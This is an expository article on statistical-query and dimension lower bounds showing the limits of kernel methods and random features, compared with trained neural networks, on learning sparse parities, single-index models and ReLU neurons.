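# Statistical-query lower bounds and the limits of kernel methods for learning with neural networks

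## Fixed features, trained features and what it means to fail

Learning theory studies how much data and computation an algorithm needs to predict well. Much of the theory of neural networks compares two kinds of algorithm. A kernel method fixes its features, which are functions of the input, before it sees any labels, and then learns only how to weight them. A neural network trained by gradient descent can change its features as it learns. Kernel methods are much easier to analyse, and since about 2018 theorists have known that very wide networks can, under some conditions, behave almost exactly like them. Lower bounds show the limits of this similarity. On certain families of problems that trained networks can learn, any method with fixed features must either fail or use a very large amount of data or computation. Related lower bounds apply similar reasoning to gradient descent itself,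 using the statistical query model, in which an algorithm sees only approximate averages over the data.

### Predicting labels and measuring success

In supervised learning an algorithm receives n examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), independent draws from an unknown distribution. The input x has d coordinates and the label y is a number. The algorithm outputs a predictor f, and its population loss is the average squared error on fresh data:

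L(f) = ½ E[(f(x) − y)²].

(Some authors drop the ½.) The algorithm cannot compute this average, so it minimises the same quantity over its n examples.

A loss means little without a baseline. The usual one is the null predictor, which outputs zero on every input, or the best constant if the labels do not average to zero. With labels +1 and −1 the null predictor's loss is exactly ½. Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels*, call the improvement ½ − L(f) the edge of f. Expanding the square gives

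edge of f = E[y f(x)] − ½ E[f(x)²].

If we also multiply f by the best constant, the edge becomes (E[y f(x)])² / (2 E[f(x)²]). So under squared loss, a optimally rescaled predictor has an edge exactly when it correlates with the label, which is why so many of the lower bounds are proved by calculating correlations.

### Linear models over fixed features

The simplest predictor is linear, f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩, where ⟨w, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. A richer predictor computes p functions of the input, φ(x) = (φ₁(x), …, φₚ(x)), and takes a linear combination of them, f(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, give the example of a single number x with features 1, x, x², …, xᵖ⁻¹, whose linear combinations are all the polynomials of degree below p. The model is nonlinear in x but still linear in w, so fitting it is ordinary least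 squares, which has no bad local minima. The features are fixed if the learner chooses them before seeing any labels.

Every feature map defines a kernel,

K(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩,

a measure of how similar two inputs look through those features. Formally, a kernel is any symmetric function of two inputs whose matrix of values, on any finite set of inputs, has no negative eigenvalues. The number of features may be infinite, as long as one can compute K.

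A function can be a weighted sum of the features and still be hard to learn, because the weights may have to be very large. The kernel norm ‖f‖_K measures this as the length of the shortest weight vector w with f(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩. With the two features x₁ and x₂/10, for example, the function x₁ has norm 1, while the function x₂ needs a weight of 10 and so has norm 10. The norm controls how much data the method needs. Let R be the largest length that φ(x) can have. As Malach and colleagues note, a kernel method can learn the functions with R‖f‖_K ≤ B to within error ε from O(B²/ε²) samples. A fixed-feature method is therefore limited by both the number of features p and the norm bound B, and a typical lower bound shows that low error is impossible unless at least one of them is very large.

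The standard way to fit such a model is kernel ridge regression, which minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖f‖_K²,

where λ ≥ 0 sets how heavily the method penalises large norm. The representer theorem gives the form of the solution:

f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ).

This holds because w splits into a part inside the span of the training features φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ) and a part orthogonal to it. The orthogonal part doesn't affect predictions on the training inputs and only adds to the norm, so it is zero in the minimiser. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) gives the coefficients for λ > 0 as a = (λI + Kₙ)⁻¹y, where Kₙ is the n × n matrix of kernel values K(xᵢ, xⱼ). Computing them requires only the inner products of the features, so the method can run even with infinitely many features. The labels affect only the n coefficients, because the training inputs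 alone determine the n functions K(·, xᵢ).

### Why a lower bound needs a class of targets

No theorem can show that all kernel methods fail on one particular target. Malach and colleagues point out that a kernel could always have the target function itself as its single feature. That kernel would learn the target perfectly but be useless for anything else. A learning problem therefore has to be a family of N candidate targets, and a method solves it only if it succeeds on every one.

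The learner must fix its features before the target is chosen from the family. If the target were chosen first, kernels would look as strong as networks, because once gradient descent has trained a network to low error, the tangent kernel (defined below) at the final weights allows equally good predictions. But one cannot write down that kernel without already knowing which target the network was learning.

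### Networks with frozen and trained layers

A two-layer network with m hidden units computes

f(x; θ) = a₁σ(⟨w₁, x⟩) + … + aₘσ(⟨wₘ, x⟩).

Here σ is a fixed nonlinear function such as max(0, z), and θ consists of the inner weight vectors wⱼ and the scalar outer weights aⱼ. Suppose we draw the inner vectors at random and train only the aⱼ. The model is then linear in the m random features σ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩). If the features are scaled by 1/√m, the model's kernel is an average over the hidden units, and as m grows it converges to the expected value of σ(⟨w, x⟩)σ(⟨w, x′⟩) over a random w. Random features therefore give a finite, noisy approximation to the kernel method with this limiting kernel.

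Training the whole network usually means gradient descent. Each step moves the weights a small distance η against the gradient of the training loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same but estimates the gradient from one randomly chosen example or a small batch. Online SGD uses each example only once, so each step follows an unbiased estimate of the population gradient, and with one example per step the number of steps equals the number of samples. Malach and colleagues work with a more abstract version, in which each step may use any vector within distance τ of the true population gradient. Averaging over n examples achieves a τ that shrinks like 1/√n. Such a gradient is an average over the data, accurate up to a tolerance, as is the answer to a statistical query.

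Now expand the network to first order around its initial weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ⟨θ − θ₀, ∇f(x; θ₀)⟩,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The right-hand side may be very nonlinear in x, but it is linear in θ. It is a linear model whose features are the entries of ∇f(x; θ₀), one for each weight in the network, plus an offset equal to the untrained network's output. The corresponding kernel,

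K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), ∇f(x′; θ₀)⟩,

is the tangent kernel. For the two-layer network the derivative with respect to aⱼ is σ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩), which is the random feature from before. The derivative with respect to wⱼ is aⱼσ′(⟨wⱼ, x⟩)x, a vector of d further features. The linearised network therefore has m(d + 1) features in all, and it contains the random-features model as a part.

A single hidden unit shows what the approximation loses. Let d = 2 and σ(z) = z², and start from a = 1 and w = (1, 0). The network's output is a⟨w, x⟩², and its gradient features at the start are x₁², 2x₁² and 2x₁x₂. No linear combination of these equals x₂², so the linear model cannot represent that function. The network can represent it with a = 1 and w = (0, 1), though whether gradient descent would find those weights is a separate question.

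*Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), which introduced the tangent kernel under that name, shows that the kernel is random at initialization and varies during training, but becomes deterministic and stays constant in the limit of infinite width. Training is in the tangent-kernel regime when the weights move too little to change the gradient features appreciably, and the network then behaves like a kernel method. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, cautions that a theorem about this regime may explain why wide networks converge without explaining feature learning, in which training changes the hidden layers so that the features come to depend on the labels.

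### Parities and Hermite polynomials

A proof that a feature set misses many targets at once should use targets that have little correlation with each other, again measured by E[f(x)g(x)]. An orthonormal basis is a set of mutually uncorrelated functions, each with mean square 1, that together can express every function of interest. The lower bounds use two such bases.

The first basis lives on the cube, where each of the d input coordinates is +1 or −1 and all 2ᵈ inputs are equally likely. A parity is the product of some subset of the coordinates. With three bits there are eight of them:

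1, x₁, x₂, x₃, x₁x₂, x₁x₃, x₂x₃, x₁x₂x₃.

Any two distinct parities are uncorrelated. For instance, x₁x₂ times x₂x₃ equals x₁x₃, because x₂² = 1, and x₁x₃ averages to zero. The lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) prove that the 2ᵈ parities form an orthonormal basis, so every function on the cube is a unique weighted sum of them. The majority vote of three bits, for example, is ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

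A function is sparse if it depends on only a few of its d input coordinates. A k-sparse parity is the product of k unknown coordinates, which the learner has to identify. With d = 100 and k = 5, there are about 75 million candidates, and any two are uncorrelated.

When the inputs are Gaussian (each coordinate an independent standard normal variable), Hermite polynomials take the place of parities. *Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions* (2009) lists the first four in one variable:

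| Degree | Polynomial |
|---|---|
| 0 | h₀(z) = 1 |
| 1 | h₁(z) = z |
| 2 | h₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2 |
| 3 | h₃(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6 |

The constants √2 and √6 make each polynomial's mean square equal to 1. Some papers omit them, so coefficients can differ by these factors. For inputs with several coordinates, the basis consists of products of Hermite polynomials, one per coordinate. A function's Hermite expansion separates it by degree. For example, z² = h₀ + √2 h₂ has no degree-1 part, so it is uncorrelated with z.

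Gaussian inputs have no preferred axes, so the natural counterpart of a sparse function is one that depends on a few directions. A single-index model has the form y = g(⟨u, x⟩), perhaps with noise, where u is an unknown unit vector and the link function g takes one variable. A multi-index model uses a few directions instead of one. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, trace these models to a long line of work in statistics. They attribute the recent interest to the models' use as a test of feature learning, since a learner that finds u has reduced a d-dimensional problem to a one-dimensional one.

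Hermite polynomials make it easy to compare single-index targets. Let g have Hermite coefficients α₀, α₁, α₂, … and let u and v be two directions with overlap m = ⟨u, v⟩. Bruna and Hsu derive

E[g(⟨u, x⟩) g(⟨v, x⟩)] = α₀² + α₁²m + α₂²m² + α₃²m³ + …

Two random directions in 10,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.01. If g = h₃, the corresponding targets have a correlation of about one in a million. Because there are a great many such directions, a single link function generates a large family of nearly uncorrelated targets, much as the choice of subset does for parities.

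### Degrees of failure

A weak learner achieves a small edge on every target in the family, usually at least 1/poly(d). A strong learner can bring the error below any ε > 0. Theorems showing that kernels "fail" differ in which of these they rule out, as three small cases on the uniform cube illustrate.

Let the features be the raw coordinates x₁, …, x_d and the target x₁x₂. Every linear combination of the features is uncorrelated with the target, so the edge is zero. In high-dimensional theorems, the edge is seldom exactly zero but shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial in d, or even exponentially.

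With the same features, the best linear predictor of the majority of three unknown coordinates is half their sum. It has an edge of ⅜ and a loss of ⅛. The features cannot express the target's cubic term, so no amount of data will lower that loss, and the method can learn this target weakly but not strongly.

Finally, we can enlarge the feature set to all products of at most three coordinates. Majority is now an exact linear combination of the features, so zero error is possible, but with d = 1000 the model has about 167 million features for a target that depends on three bits. The objection here is to the resources the method needs, and its strength depends on which resource is counted (samples, features or norm) and on how much a trained network needs for the same task.

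The difference between the first two cases matters because an algorithm may be able to build on an edge. Malach and colleagues ask whether gradient descent only ever amplifies an edge that the tangent kernel already had. Examples where the kernel reaches moderate error and the network reaches low error cannot answer that question, because the kernel has an edge in all of them.

### Known and unknown input distributions

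Claims also differ in what the learner may know about the inputs. In the fixed-distribution setting, the learner knows the distribution of x but not the target, so it may tailor its features to that distribution, for example by studying unlabelled inputs. In distribution-free learning, a single method must work for every input distribution.

A fixed-distribution lower bound is stronger than a distribution-free one, because it shows that the method fails even when its features are tuned to the input distribution. A distribution-free lower bound does not rule out that a different kernel for each input distribution would do well. For positive guarantees, the distribution-free version is stronger.

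A fixed-distribution bound applies only to its own distribution, however. Parities are uncorrelated under uniform bits, but they can be correlated when the bits are independent and each averages ½ instead of 0. The product of x₁ and x₁x₂ is x₂, which now averages ½, so a linear predictor over the raw coordinates can correlate with the target x₁x₂, which it could not do under uniform bits.

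## Why a fixed set of features cannot fit many unrelated targets

A single feature can't correlate strongly with many unrelated targets. If the targets are mutually uncorrelated, and the feature and each target have mean square 1, the squares of the feature's correlations with the targets add up to at most 1. A feature that matches one target exactly therefore has zero correlation with the rest. Adding up this limit over a set of features gives a lower bound on how many features the set needs to fit all the targets.

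### The dimension bound

Take N targets h₁, …, h_N, each with mean square 1 under a fixed input distribution. Their Gram matrix G is the N × N matrix of correlations E[hᵢ(x)hⱼ(x)]. Its largest eigenvalue, ‖G‖, is 1 if the targets are uncorrelated and N if they are all the same function. Let V be the set of all linear combinations of m fixed features. For each target, find the function in V with the smallest mean squared error, and let ε be the average of these N errors. (This error omits the ½ in the loss L, so the null predictor has ε = 1.) Then

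m ≥ N(1 − ε) / ‖G‖.

*The merged-staircase property* (2022) proves the bound in this form. To follow the proof, choose functions u₁, …, uₘ that are mutually uncorrelated, have mean square 1 and have the same linear combinations as the features. The best approximation to hᵢ in V is its projection, which has coefficients E[hᵢuₖ]. By Pythagoras's theorem, the error is whatever the projection leaves of the target's unit length:

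error on hᵢ = 1 − Σₖ E[hᵢuₖ]².

Averaging over the targets and swapping the order of the sums gives

1 − ε = (1/N) Σₖ Σᵢ E[hᵢuₖ]².

The inner sum is the total squared correlation of one function uₖ with all N targets. To bound it, drop the index k and write bᵢ = E[hᵢu]. Then

Σᵢ bᵢ² = E[u · Σᵢ bᵢhᵢ] ≤ √(E[(Σᵢ bᵢhᵢ)²]) = √(bᵀGb) ≤ √‖G‖ · √(Σᵢ bᵢ²).

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second follows from the definition of the largest eigenvalue. Dividing by √(Σᵢ bᵢ²) and squaring gives Σᵢ bᵢ² ≤ ‖G‖. Each of the m functions therefore adds at most ‖G‖/N to 1 − ε, so 1 − ε ≤ m‖G‖/N, which rearranges to the bound.

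The bound is exact for uncorrelated targets. If the features are m of the N targets, the error is 0 on those m and 1 on the others, so the average error is 1 − m/N.

*Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (Hsu, 2025) proves a slightly weaker version, in which 1 + √(Σ_{i≠j} Gᵢⱼ²) replaces ‖G‖. The difference can matter when some targets are correlated. Suppose the targets come in pairs, with correlation ½ inside each pair and 0 otherwise. Then ‖G‖ = 3/2, and the bound is (2/3)N(1 − ε). Hsu's denominator is 1 + √N/2, which gives only about 2√N(1 − ε). Hsu's theorem also allows V to be random, with m as its expected dimension, so it covers random features.

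The bound can also be weak because all the targets share an easy part. Let S range over the sets of five coordinates, let x_S be the parity on S, and consider the targets (x₁ + x_S)/√2. Every two have a correlation of at least ½, so ‖G‖ is at least about N/2 and the bound requires only about two features. *The merged-staircase property* deals with this by projecting everything onto a subspace that excludes the shared part. Once x₁ is removed, the remaining pieces x_S/√2 are uncorrelated and have mean square ½. The single fixed feature x₁ is therefore enough to learn the class weakly, with an average error of ½, but learning it strongly is hard because any average error ε below ½ requires at least N(1 − 2ε) features.

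Hsu traces the argument to a lemma in Barron (1993), *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, and lists several later papers that reused it. Barron compared how well networks and linear methods approximate functions of d variables that satisfy a certain smoothness condition. He showed that a network with m hidden units can achieve a squared error of order 1/m, while the worst-case squared error with m fixed features is at least of order m^(−2/d). Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 in 20 dimensions would take about 100 hidden units or 10²⁰ fixed features. Kůrková and Sanguineti (2002), in *Comparison of Worst Case Errors in Linear and Neural Network Approximation*, restate the comparison in terms of adjustable parameters. Each hidden unit has d + 2 parameters, so the 100 units have 2,200, still far fewer than 10²⁰. Barron's result concerns which functions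 a network can represent, not whether gradient descent would find the right weights.

### From features to samples

A kernel may have infinitely many features, in which case the bound on m alone does not limit it. However, by the representer theorem, a kernel method trained on n examples outputs a combination of the n functions K(·, xᵢ), and the labels affect only the coefficients. These functions span a space of dimension at most n, so we can apply the dimension bound with this span as V. If the kernel has p features, the predictor also lies in a space of dimension p, so *The merged-staircase property* concludes that

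min(n, p) ≥ N(1 − ε) / ‖G‖.

The bound applies to every kernel, even one designed specifically for the input distribution and the class of targets. It also applies however the coefficients are computed, so better regularisation or more computing time cannot help. Because ε is an average over the class, at least one target has an error of ε or more.

For example, the 5-sparse parities on d = 100 uniform random bits number 75,287,520 and are uncorrelated, so ‖G‖ = 1. To achieve an average squared error of 0.1, a kernel method needs at least

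0.9 × 75,287,520 = 67,758,768

samples, and at least as many features. With one million samples, its average error is at least 0.987, barely better than always predicting zero.

The need for 67.8 million samples comes from fixing the features in advance, since far fewer samples contain enough information to identify the target. A wrong parity agrees with each random label with probability ½, so the expected number of wrong parities that fit all 40 of 40 random examples is 75 million divided by 2⁴⁰, or less than 0.0001. An algorithm that tried every candidate would almost always find the right one from 40 examples, though the search would take a long time.

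### The step that uses label-independence

After swapping the sums, the proof bounds Σᵢ E[hᵢuₖ]² for one function uₖ, which must be the same for every target. Any method that beats the bound therefore has to use features that vary with the target. If the features could depend on the labels, for example, the learner could use hᵢ itself as its only feature whenever hᵢ was the target, and m = 1 would be enough for zero error.

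The features may depend on the inputs, however, and Hsu notes that the learner may even choose the inputs, as long as it does so before seeing any labels. Choosing the inputs would greatly help other algorithms learn parities. Take 100 inputs, each with one coordinate equal to −1 and the other 99 equal to +1. The label of each input is −1 exactly when the flipped coordinate belongs to the parity, so the 100 labels determine the target. A kernel method trained on the same 100 examples still has an average error above 0.99999 on the 5-sparse parities, because its predictor lies in a 100-dimensional space. Hsu adds that efficient algorithms can learn parities from inputs chosen in advance even when the labels are noisy. No efficient algorithm is known for noisy labels on random inputs.

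A learner can make limited use of the labels by training with M different kernels and keeping the one that does best on held-out examples. Every predictor it could output still lies in the sum of M spaces, each of dimension at most n, so the bound holds with Mn in place of n. Choosing among 1,000 kernels can reduce the required number of samples at most a thousandfold, to about 67,800 in the example.

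Changing the penalty on the weights has a much larger effect. Kernel methods penalise the sum of squared weights, and the representer theorem relies on this. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020) point out in *Approximate is Good Enough* that penalising the sum of absolute weights instead makes every finite class learnable, if each of its targets is one of the features. This penalty favours solutions with few features, and the labels determine which ones. The method avoids the bound on samples, but it must still store and search all 75 million features. Training a network's hidden layers also lets the features depend on the labels, but without listing every candidate.

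### Kernels with bounded norm

The sample bound covers kernels with infinitely many features, but only for predictors learned from n examples. One can also ask whether a kernel has any good predictor of moderate norm, even with unlimited data. This matters because the standard guarantees for kernel methods depend on the norm.

Every finite class of targets h₁, …, h_N has a kernel that can represent all of them. If the targets take values +1 and −1, one such kernel comes from the feature map φ(x) = (h₁(x), …, h_N(x))/√N, whose length is always 1. Each target is √N times one of the features. If the targets are uncorrelated, each has kernel norm √N, which is about 8,677 for the 5-sparse parities, and no other kernel can do much better.

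Malach and colleagues prove this using a result of Kamath and colleagues. Suppose the N targets are uncorrelated, the feature vectors have length at most 1, and for every target some predictor of norm at most B has an edge of at least γ. Then B² is at least a constant times γ³N. The proof uses a random projection to reduce the kernel to finitely many features. Projecting onto p dimensions changes a typical prediction by about B/√p, so with p of order B²/γ² the predictors keep an edge of at least γ/2. The dimension bound requires p to be at least γN, so B²/γ² must be at least a constant times γN, which gives the result.

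A direct calculation improves γ³ to γ². Let the predictor for target hᵢ be ⟨wᵢ, φ(x)⟩, with wᵢ of length at most B. Its edge is at most its correlation with the target, which satisfies

E[hᵢ(x)⟨wᵢ, φ(x)⟩] = ⟨wᵢ, E[hᵢ(x)φ(x)]⟩ ≤ B · ‖E[hᵢ(x)φ(x)]‖.

We showed above that the squared correlations of any function of mean square 1 with the targets add up to at most ‖G‖. Applying this to each coordinate of φ, and using the fact that φ(x) has length at most 1, gives Σᵢ ‖E[hᵢφ]‖² ≤ ‖G‖. The average of ‖E[hᵢφ]‖ over the targets is therefore at most √(‖G‖/N), so

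γ ≤ B√(‖G‖/N), or B ≥ γ√(N/‖G‖).

An average squared error of 0.1 corresponds to an edge of 0.45. Reaching that edge on the 5-sparse parities requires a norm B of at least about 3,900. The number of samples in the usual guarantee grows with B², which is then at least 15 million.

### Random features and approximate fits

Kamath and colleagues wanted a measure of difficulty that is both necessary and sufficient for learning with fixed features. Earlier measures required one feature map to represent every target exactly, but a learner can tolerate a small error, and in practice its features are often random, as in the tangent kernel of a randomly initialised network. Kamath and colleagues therefore define the probabilistic dimension complexity of a class as the smallest p for which there is a probability distribution over p-dimensional feature maps such that, for every target in the class,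 the best linear predictor has an expected loss of at most ε. A companion definition limits the norm of the weights instead of the number of features.

For a known input distribution, they prove that any linear or kernel method needs at least as many samples as this complexity. They turn the learning method into a random feature map by drawing n unlabeled inputs and projecting the original features onto the span of φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ). The projected features have at most n dimensions, and by the representer theorem, a linear function of them can represent the predictor the method would have learned from those inputs. A method that succeeds with n samples therefore yields a random feature map of at most n dimensions that works for the whole class. This argument holds for any loss.

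For squared loss, a lower bound on the complexity follows from the SQ dimension, which also limits how well algorithms can learn from approximate averages. Kamath and colleagues define it as the largest t for which the class contains t targets whose pairwise correlations are at most 1/(2t) in size. Each row of the Gram matrix of these targets then has a 1 on the diagonal and other entries whose absolute values add up to less than ½. It follows that all its eigenvalues lie between ½ and 3/2. Putting ‖G‖ ≤ 3/2 into the dimension bound gives

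m ≥ ⅔(1 − ε)t.

Kamath and colleagues use the smallest eigenvalue instead. Arrange the targets as the rows of a matrix. The predictions form a matrix of rank at most m, so they must miss at least t − m independent directions, and each of these adds at least ½ to the total squared error. The total is at most εt, so (t − m)/2 ≤ εt, which gives

m ≥ (1 − 2ε)t.

They write 1 − 4ε because their loss includes the factor ½. Their version is better when ε is below ¼. Above that, the version with the largest eigenvalue is better, and only that version remains useful up to the error of the null predictor. Under either version, any fixed-feature method of polynomial size fails under squared loss on a class with exponentially large SQ dimension. Kamath and colleagues use this to strengthen an earlier bound for a single ReLU neuron.

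### Classification: dimension and margin

In classification, only the sign of the prediction matters, and far fewer features may be enough. Suppose N points lie on a circle, and the i-th target labels the i-th point +1 and the others −1. A straight line can separate any one point from the rest, so three features (the two coordinates and a constant) can represent all N targets by their signs. Fitting the values +1 and −1 exactly would take N features.

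The dimension complexity of a class is the smallest p for which there are a feature map φ into p dimensions and a weight vector w_h for each classifier h such that the sign of ⟨w_h, φ(x)⟩ equals h(x) for every x and h. Margin complexity measures the norm instead. It is the smallest R for which there are features of length at most 1 and weights of length at most R with

h(x)⟨w_h, φ(x)⟩ ≥ 1 for every x and h.

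The number of features may be infinite here. Once the weights are rescaled to length 1, every point lies at least 1/R from the separating boundary, and this distance is the margin.

The norm calculation above also applies to margin complexity. The condition h(x)⟨w_h, φ(x)⟩ ≥ 1 implies that each predictor ⟨w_h, φ(x)⟩ has a correlation of at least 1 with its target h, so R ≥ √(N/‖G‖). For uncorrelated targets the bound is √N, which the feature map (h₁, …, h_N)/√N achieves. The margin complexity of the 5-sparse parities is therefore exactly √N, or about 8,677.

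Dimension complexity is harder to bound, because a set of features may get every sign right with a tiny margin. Forster (2002), in *A linear lower bound on the unbounded error probabilistic communication complexity*, proved that p ≥ √(N/‖G‖) here too, with G computed under the uniform distribution on a finite set of inputs. Changing coordinates linearly, with a matching change of the weights, leaves all the signs the same, and so does rescaling every feature vector to length 1. Forster showed that (after a slight perturbation if necessary) one can use such changes to spread the feature vectors evenly, so that E[⟨w, φ(x)⟩²] = 1/p for every w of length 1. Since |⟨w, φ(x)⟩| is at most 1, it is at least as large as its own square. If the signs are all correct, then

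E[hᵢ(x)⟨wᵢ, φ(x)⟩] = E|⟨wᵢ, φ(x)⟩| ≥ E[⟨wᵢ, φ(x)⟩²] = 1/p.

The average correlation is at most √(‖G‖/N), as before, and Forster's bound follows. Representing all 2ᵈ parities by sign therefore takes at least 2^(d/2) features. For the 5-sparse parities on 100 bits, representation by sign takes at least 8,677 features, while a squared error of 0.1 takes at least 67.8 million.

Ben-David, Eiron and Simon (2002), in *Limitations of Learning via Embeddings in Euclidean Half Spaces*, showed that large dimension and small margins are typical, even for classes that are easy to learn. They measured ease of learning by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible labelling. A class with small VC dimension can be learned from few samples by choosing any classifier in it that fits them. They proved that, for a fixed VC dimension that is not too small, almost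 all finite classes need a number of features that grows as a power of the number of possible inputs, and so exponentially in the number of input bits. These classes also cannot have margins much larger than those of a trivial embedding. The proof counts classes, so it does not identify a natural example.

Kamath and colleagues cite a classic result that dimension complexity is at most the square of margin complexity, times a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of classifiers and inputs. The proof again uses a random projection, and the logarithm arises because the projection must preserve the sign for every pair of classifier and input. Kamath and colleagues show that the dependence on the size of the class disappears if the features may be random and a small fraction of errors is allowed.

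Lower bounds on exact representation do not show that kernels fail to learn, because a learner can tolerate some errors. For a known input distribution, Kamath and colleagues use as features a finite list of classifiers, chosen so that every member of the class agrees with one on the list except on a fraction ε of inputs. The list's length depends only on ε and the VC dimension. Many of the classes that Ben-David, Eiron and Simon found hard to represent exactly are therefore easy to approximate once the learner knows the input distribution. Even without that knowledge, allowing some error can greatly reduce the number of features needed. Kamath and colleagues describe a class on d bits that needs at least 2^(c·d^¼) features for exact representation, for some constant c > 0, but only on the order of d⁴/ε random features for an error rate of ε.

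They also prove a lower bound that allows errors. The d targets are h(x) = xᵢ, each equal to one coordinate of a uniformly random input. For any error rate below ½, fixed features need a dimension proportional to d, while an algorithm that looks for the right coordinate needs only about log d samples. The gap is exponential in the number of samples, but d features is still a modest number because every input already has d coordinates.

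A super-polynomial version of this bound would be much harder to prove. Kamath and colleagues show that such a bound for any explicit class, including parities, would imply that some explicit function needs super-polynomially large threshold circuits of depth two. These circuits have two layers of gates, and each gate outputs the sign of a weighted sum. Proving that an explicit function needs such large circuits is a long-standing problem in circuit complexity. This is one reason most separations between kernels and networks use squared loss. They prove that kernels predict the label's value badly, which is weaker than proving that kernels often get its sign wrong.

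### Margin complexity and correlational queries

Margin complexity also describes what some non-kernel algorithms can learn. A correlational statistical query (CSQ) algorithm chooses functions g with values between −1 and 1 and receives the correlation E[y g(x)] to within a tolerance τ, without seeing individual examples. *Evolvability from Learning Algorithms* (Feldman, 2008) and *A Close Look to Margin Complexity and Related Parameters* (Kallweit and Simon, 2011) show that, up to polynomial factors, the margin complexity of a class determines how many queries and how small a tolerance a CSQ algorithm needs to learn the class weakly when it must work for every input distribution.

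One direction starts from a deterministic CSQ algorithm that makes q queries. Suppose that it receives the answer 0 every time. It then asks a fixed list of queries and outputs a fixed predictor, which makes q + 1 functions g₁, …, g_{q+1} in all. For every target and every input distribution, at least one of these functions must have a correlation of at least τ with the target, positive or negative. Otherwise, all the zero answers would be valid and the algorithm would output a predictor with too small an edge. (This takes the edge that counts as weak learning to be a correlation of at least τ.) Because this holds for every distribution, the minimax theorem of game theory gives coefficients αⱼ whose absolute values add up to 1, such that

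h(x) · Σⱼ αⱼgⱼ(x) ≥ τ for every input x.

The functions gⱼ/√(q + 1) therefore form a feature map of length at most 1 that represents every target with weights of length at most √(q + 1)/τ. The margin complexity is then at most √(q + 1)/τ, so a class with large margin complexity needs many queries or very accurate answers.

For the other direction, suppose a feature map φ achieves margin complexity R. The algorithm draws a random Gaussian vector v and queries the function sign⟨v, φ(x)⟩. For a suitable choice of sign, this function's expected correlation with any target is at least 2/(πR), under any input distribution. Since correlations are at most 1, a single draw has a correlation of at least 1/(πR) with probability at least 1/(πR). After a number of draws proportional to R, the algorithm has probably found a function with a detectable correlation with the target.

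This result is strong because the algorithm must work under every input distribution. If a CSQ algorithm achieves even a small edge on every distribution, with polynomially many queries and an inverse-polynomial tolerance, then some kernel classifies every input correctly with polynomial norm. If the algorithm has to work for only one distribution, the minimax step fails, and its queries guarantee only that fixed features have a small edge on that distribution.

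## Problem families on which kernels and random features fail

Parities are the standard example of a large set of uncorrelated targets, but they don't look much like the functions neural networks usually compute. Other such sets resemble those functions much more closely, including one that comes from a single neuron.

### A single ReLU neuron

A ReLU neuron computes max(0, ⟨w, x⟩ + b), where w is a weight vector and b a number called the bias. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, asked how well random features can approximate one such neuron when the inputs are Gaussian. Their features f₁, …, fₘ can be almost anything, including the units of a deep random network, as long as their distribution does not depend on the target and their size is at most exponential in d. They proved that there is a neuron with weights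 of length d³ and a bias of at most 6d⁴ + 1 for which, with high probability, any combination u₁f₁ + … + uₘfₘ with a mean squared error of 1/50 or less must satisfy

m · maxᵢ |uᵢ| ≥ e^(cd) / (200d⁴)

for some constant c > 0. Either the number of features or the largest coefficient must therefore be exponential in d. If the features start with a random linear map of the input, as in a randomly initialised network, the result holds for every weight vector of length d³.

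ReLU neurons correlate strongly with each other, so the proof first combines them into functions that do not. Adding up about 6d² ReLUs with the same w, different biases and coefficients of at most 2 gives a triangular wave ψ(⟨w, x⟩), which rises and falls many times over the range of typical inputs. Let w be a random vector of length d. Then every fixed function f with mean square 1 satisfies

E_w[(E_x[f(x)ψ(⟨w, x⟩)])²] ≤ 20e^(−cd),

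so each feature is nearly uncorrelated with almost all of the waves. If the features could approximate every ReLU very closely, they could also approximate the waves, with an error at most about 12d² times larger. At least one ReLU with weights of length d must therefore have an error of order 1/d² or more. Multiplying that neuron by d² gives weights of length d³ and an error that no longer shrinks with d.

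Yehudai and Shamir bounded the wave's correlation with each feature separately. Very large coefficients could make up for tiny correlations, so their theorem includes a condition on the coefficients. They conjectured that this condition was unnecessary, and Kamath and colleagues proved it. This follows from the argument behind the dimension bound. By the inequality above, the projection of a random wave onto the span of m features has mean squared length at most 20me^(−cd), whatever the coefficients. The wave has a mean square of at least 1/6, so a small error requires exponentially many features. By the representer theorem, a kernel method also needs exponentially many samples.

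The exponential lower bound depends on requiring very high accuracy. A neuron with weights of length d³ and no bias has a mean square of d⁶/2, so a squared error of 1/50 is a relative error of order 1/d⁶. A linear function of x explains 73% of this neuron's variance. The theorem therefore rules out strong learning by fixed features, but not weak learning. Yehudai and Shamir note that weight size can be traded against accuracy. For weights of length 1, the lower bound is exponential once the permitted error falls to about 1/(50d³).

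Gradient descent does much better on this problem. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) cites a result that training a single hidden neuron learns a target neuron from about d log d samples. The comparison is not quite exact, because such results usually leave out the bias. Yehudai and Shamir acknowledge this but don't expect the bias to be a real obstacle.

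### How many random ReLUs are enough

Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*, worked out how the number of features depends on smoothness and accuracy. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance never changes the output by more than L times that distance. A ReLU neuron with weights of length L has this property. Suppose the inputs are uniform on the solid cube [−1, 1]ᵈ, and let ε be the root mean squared error. To be able to approximate any function with Lipschitz constant L, one needs

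exp(Θ(min{(L²/ε²) log(dε²/L² + 2), d log(L²/(dε²) + 2)}))

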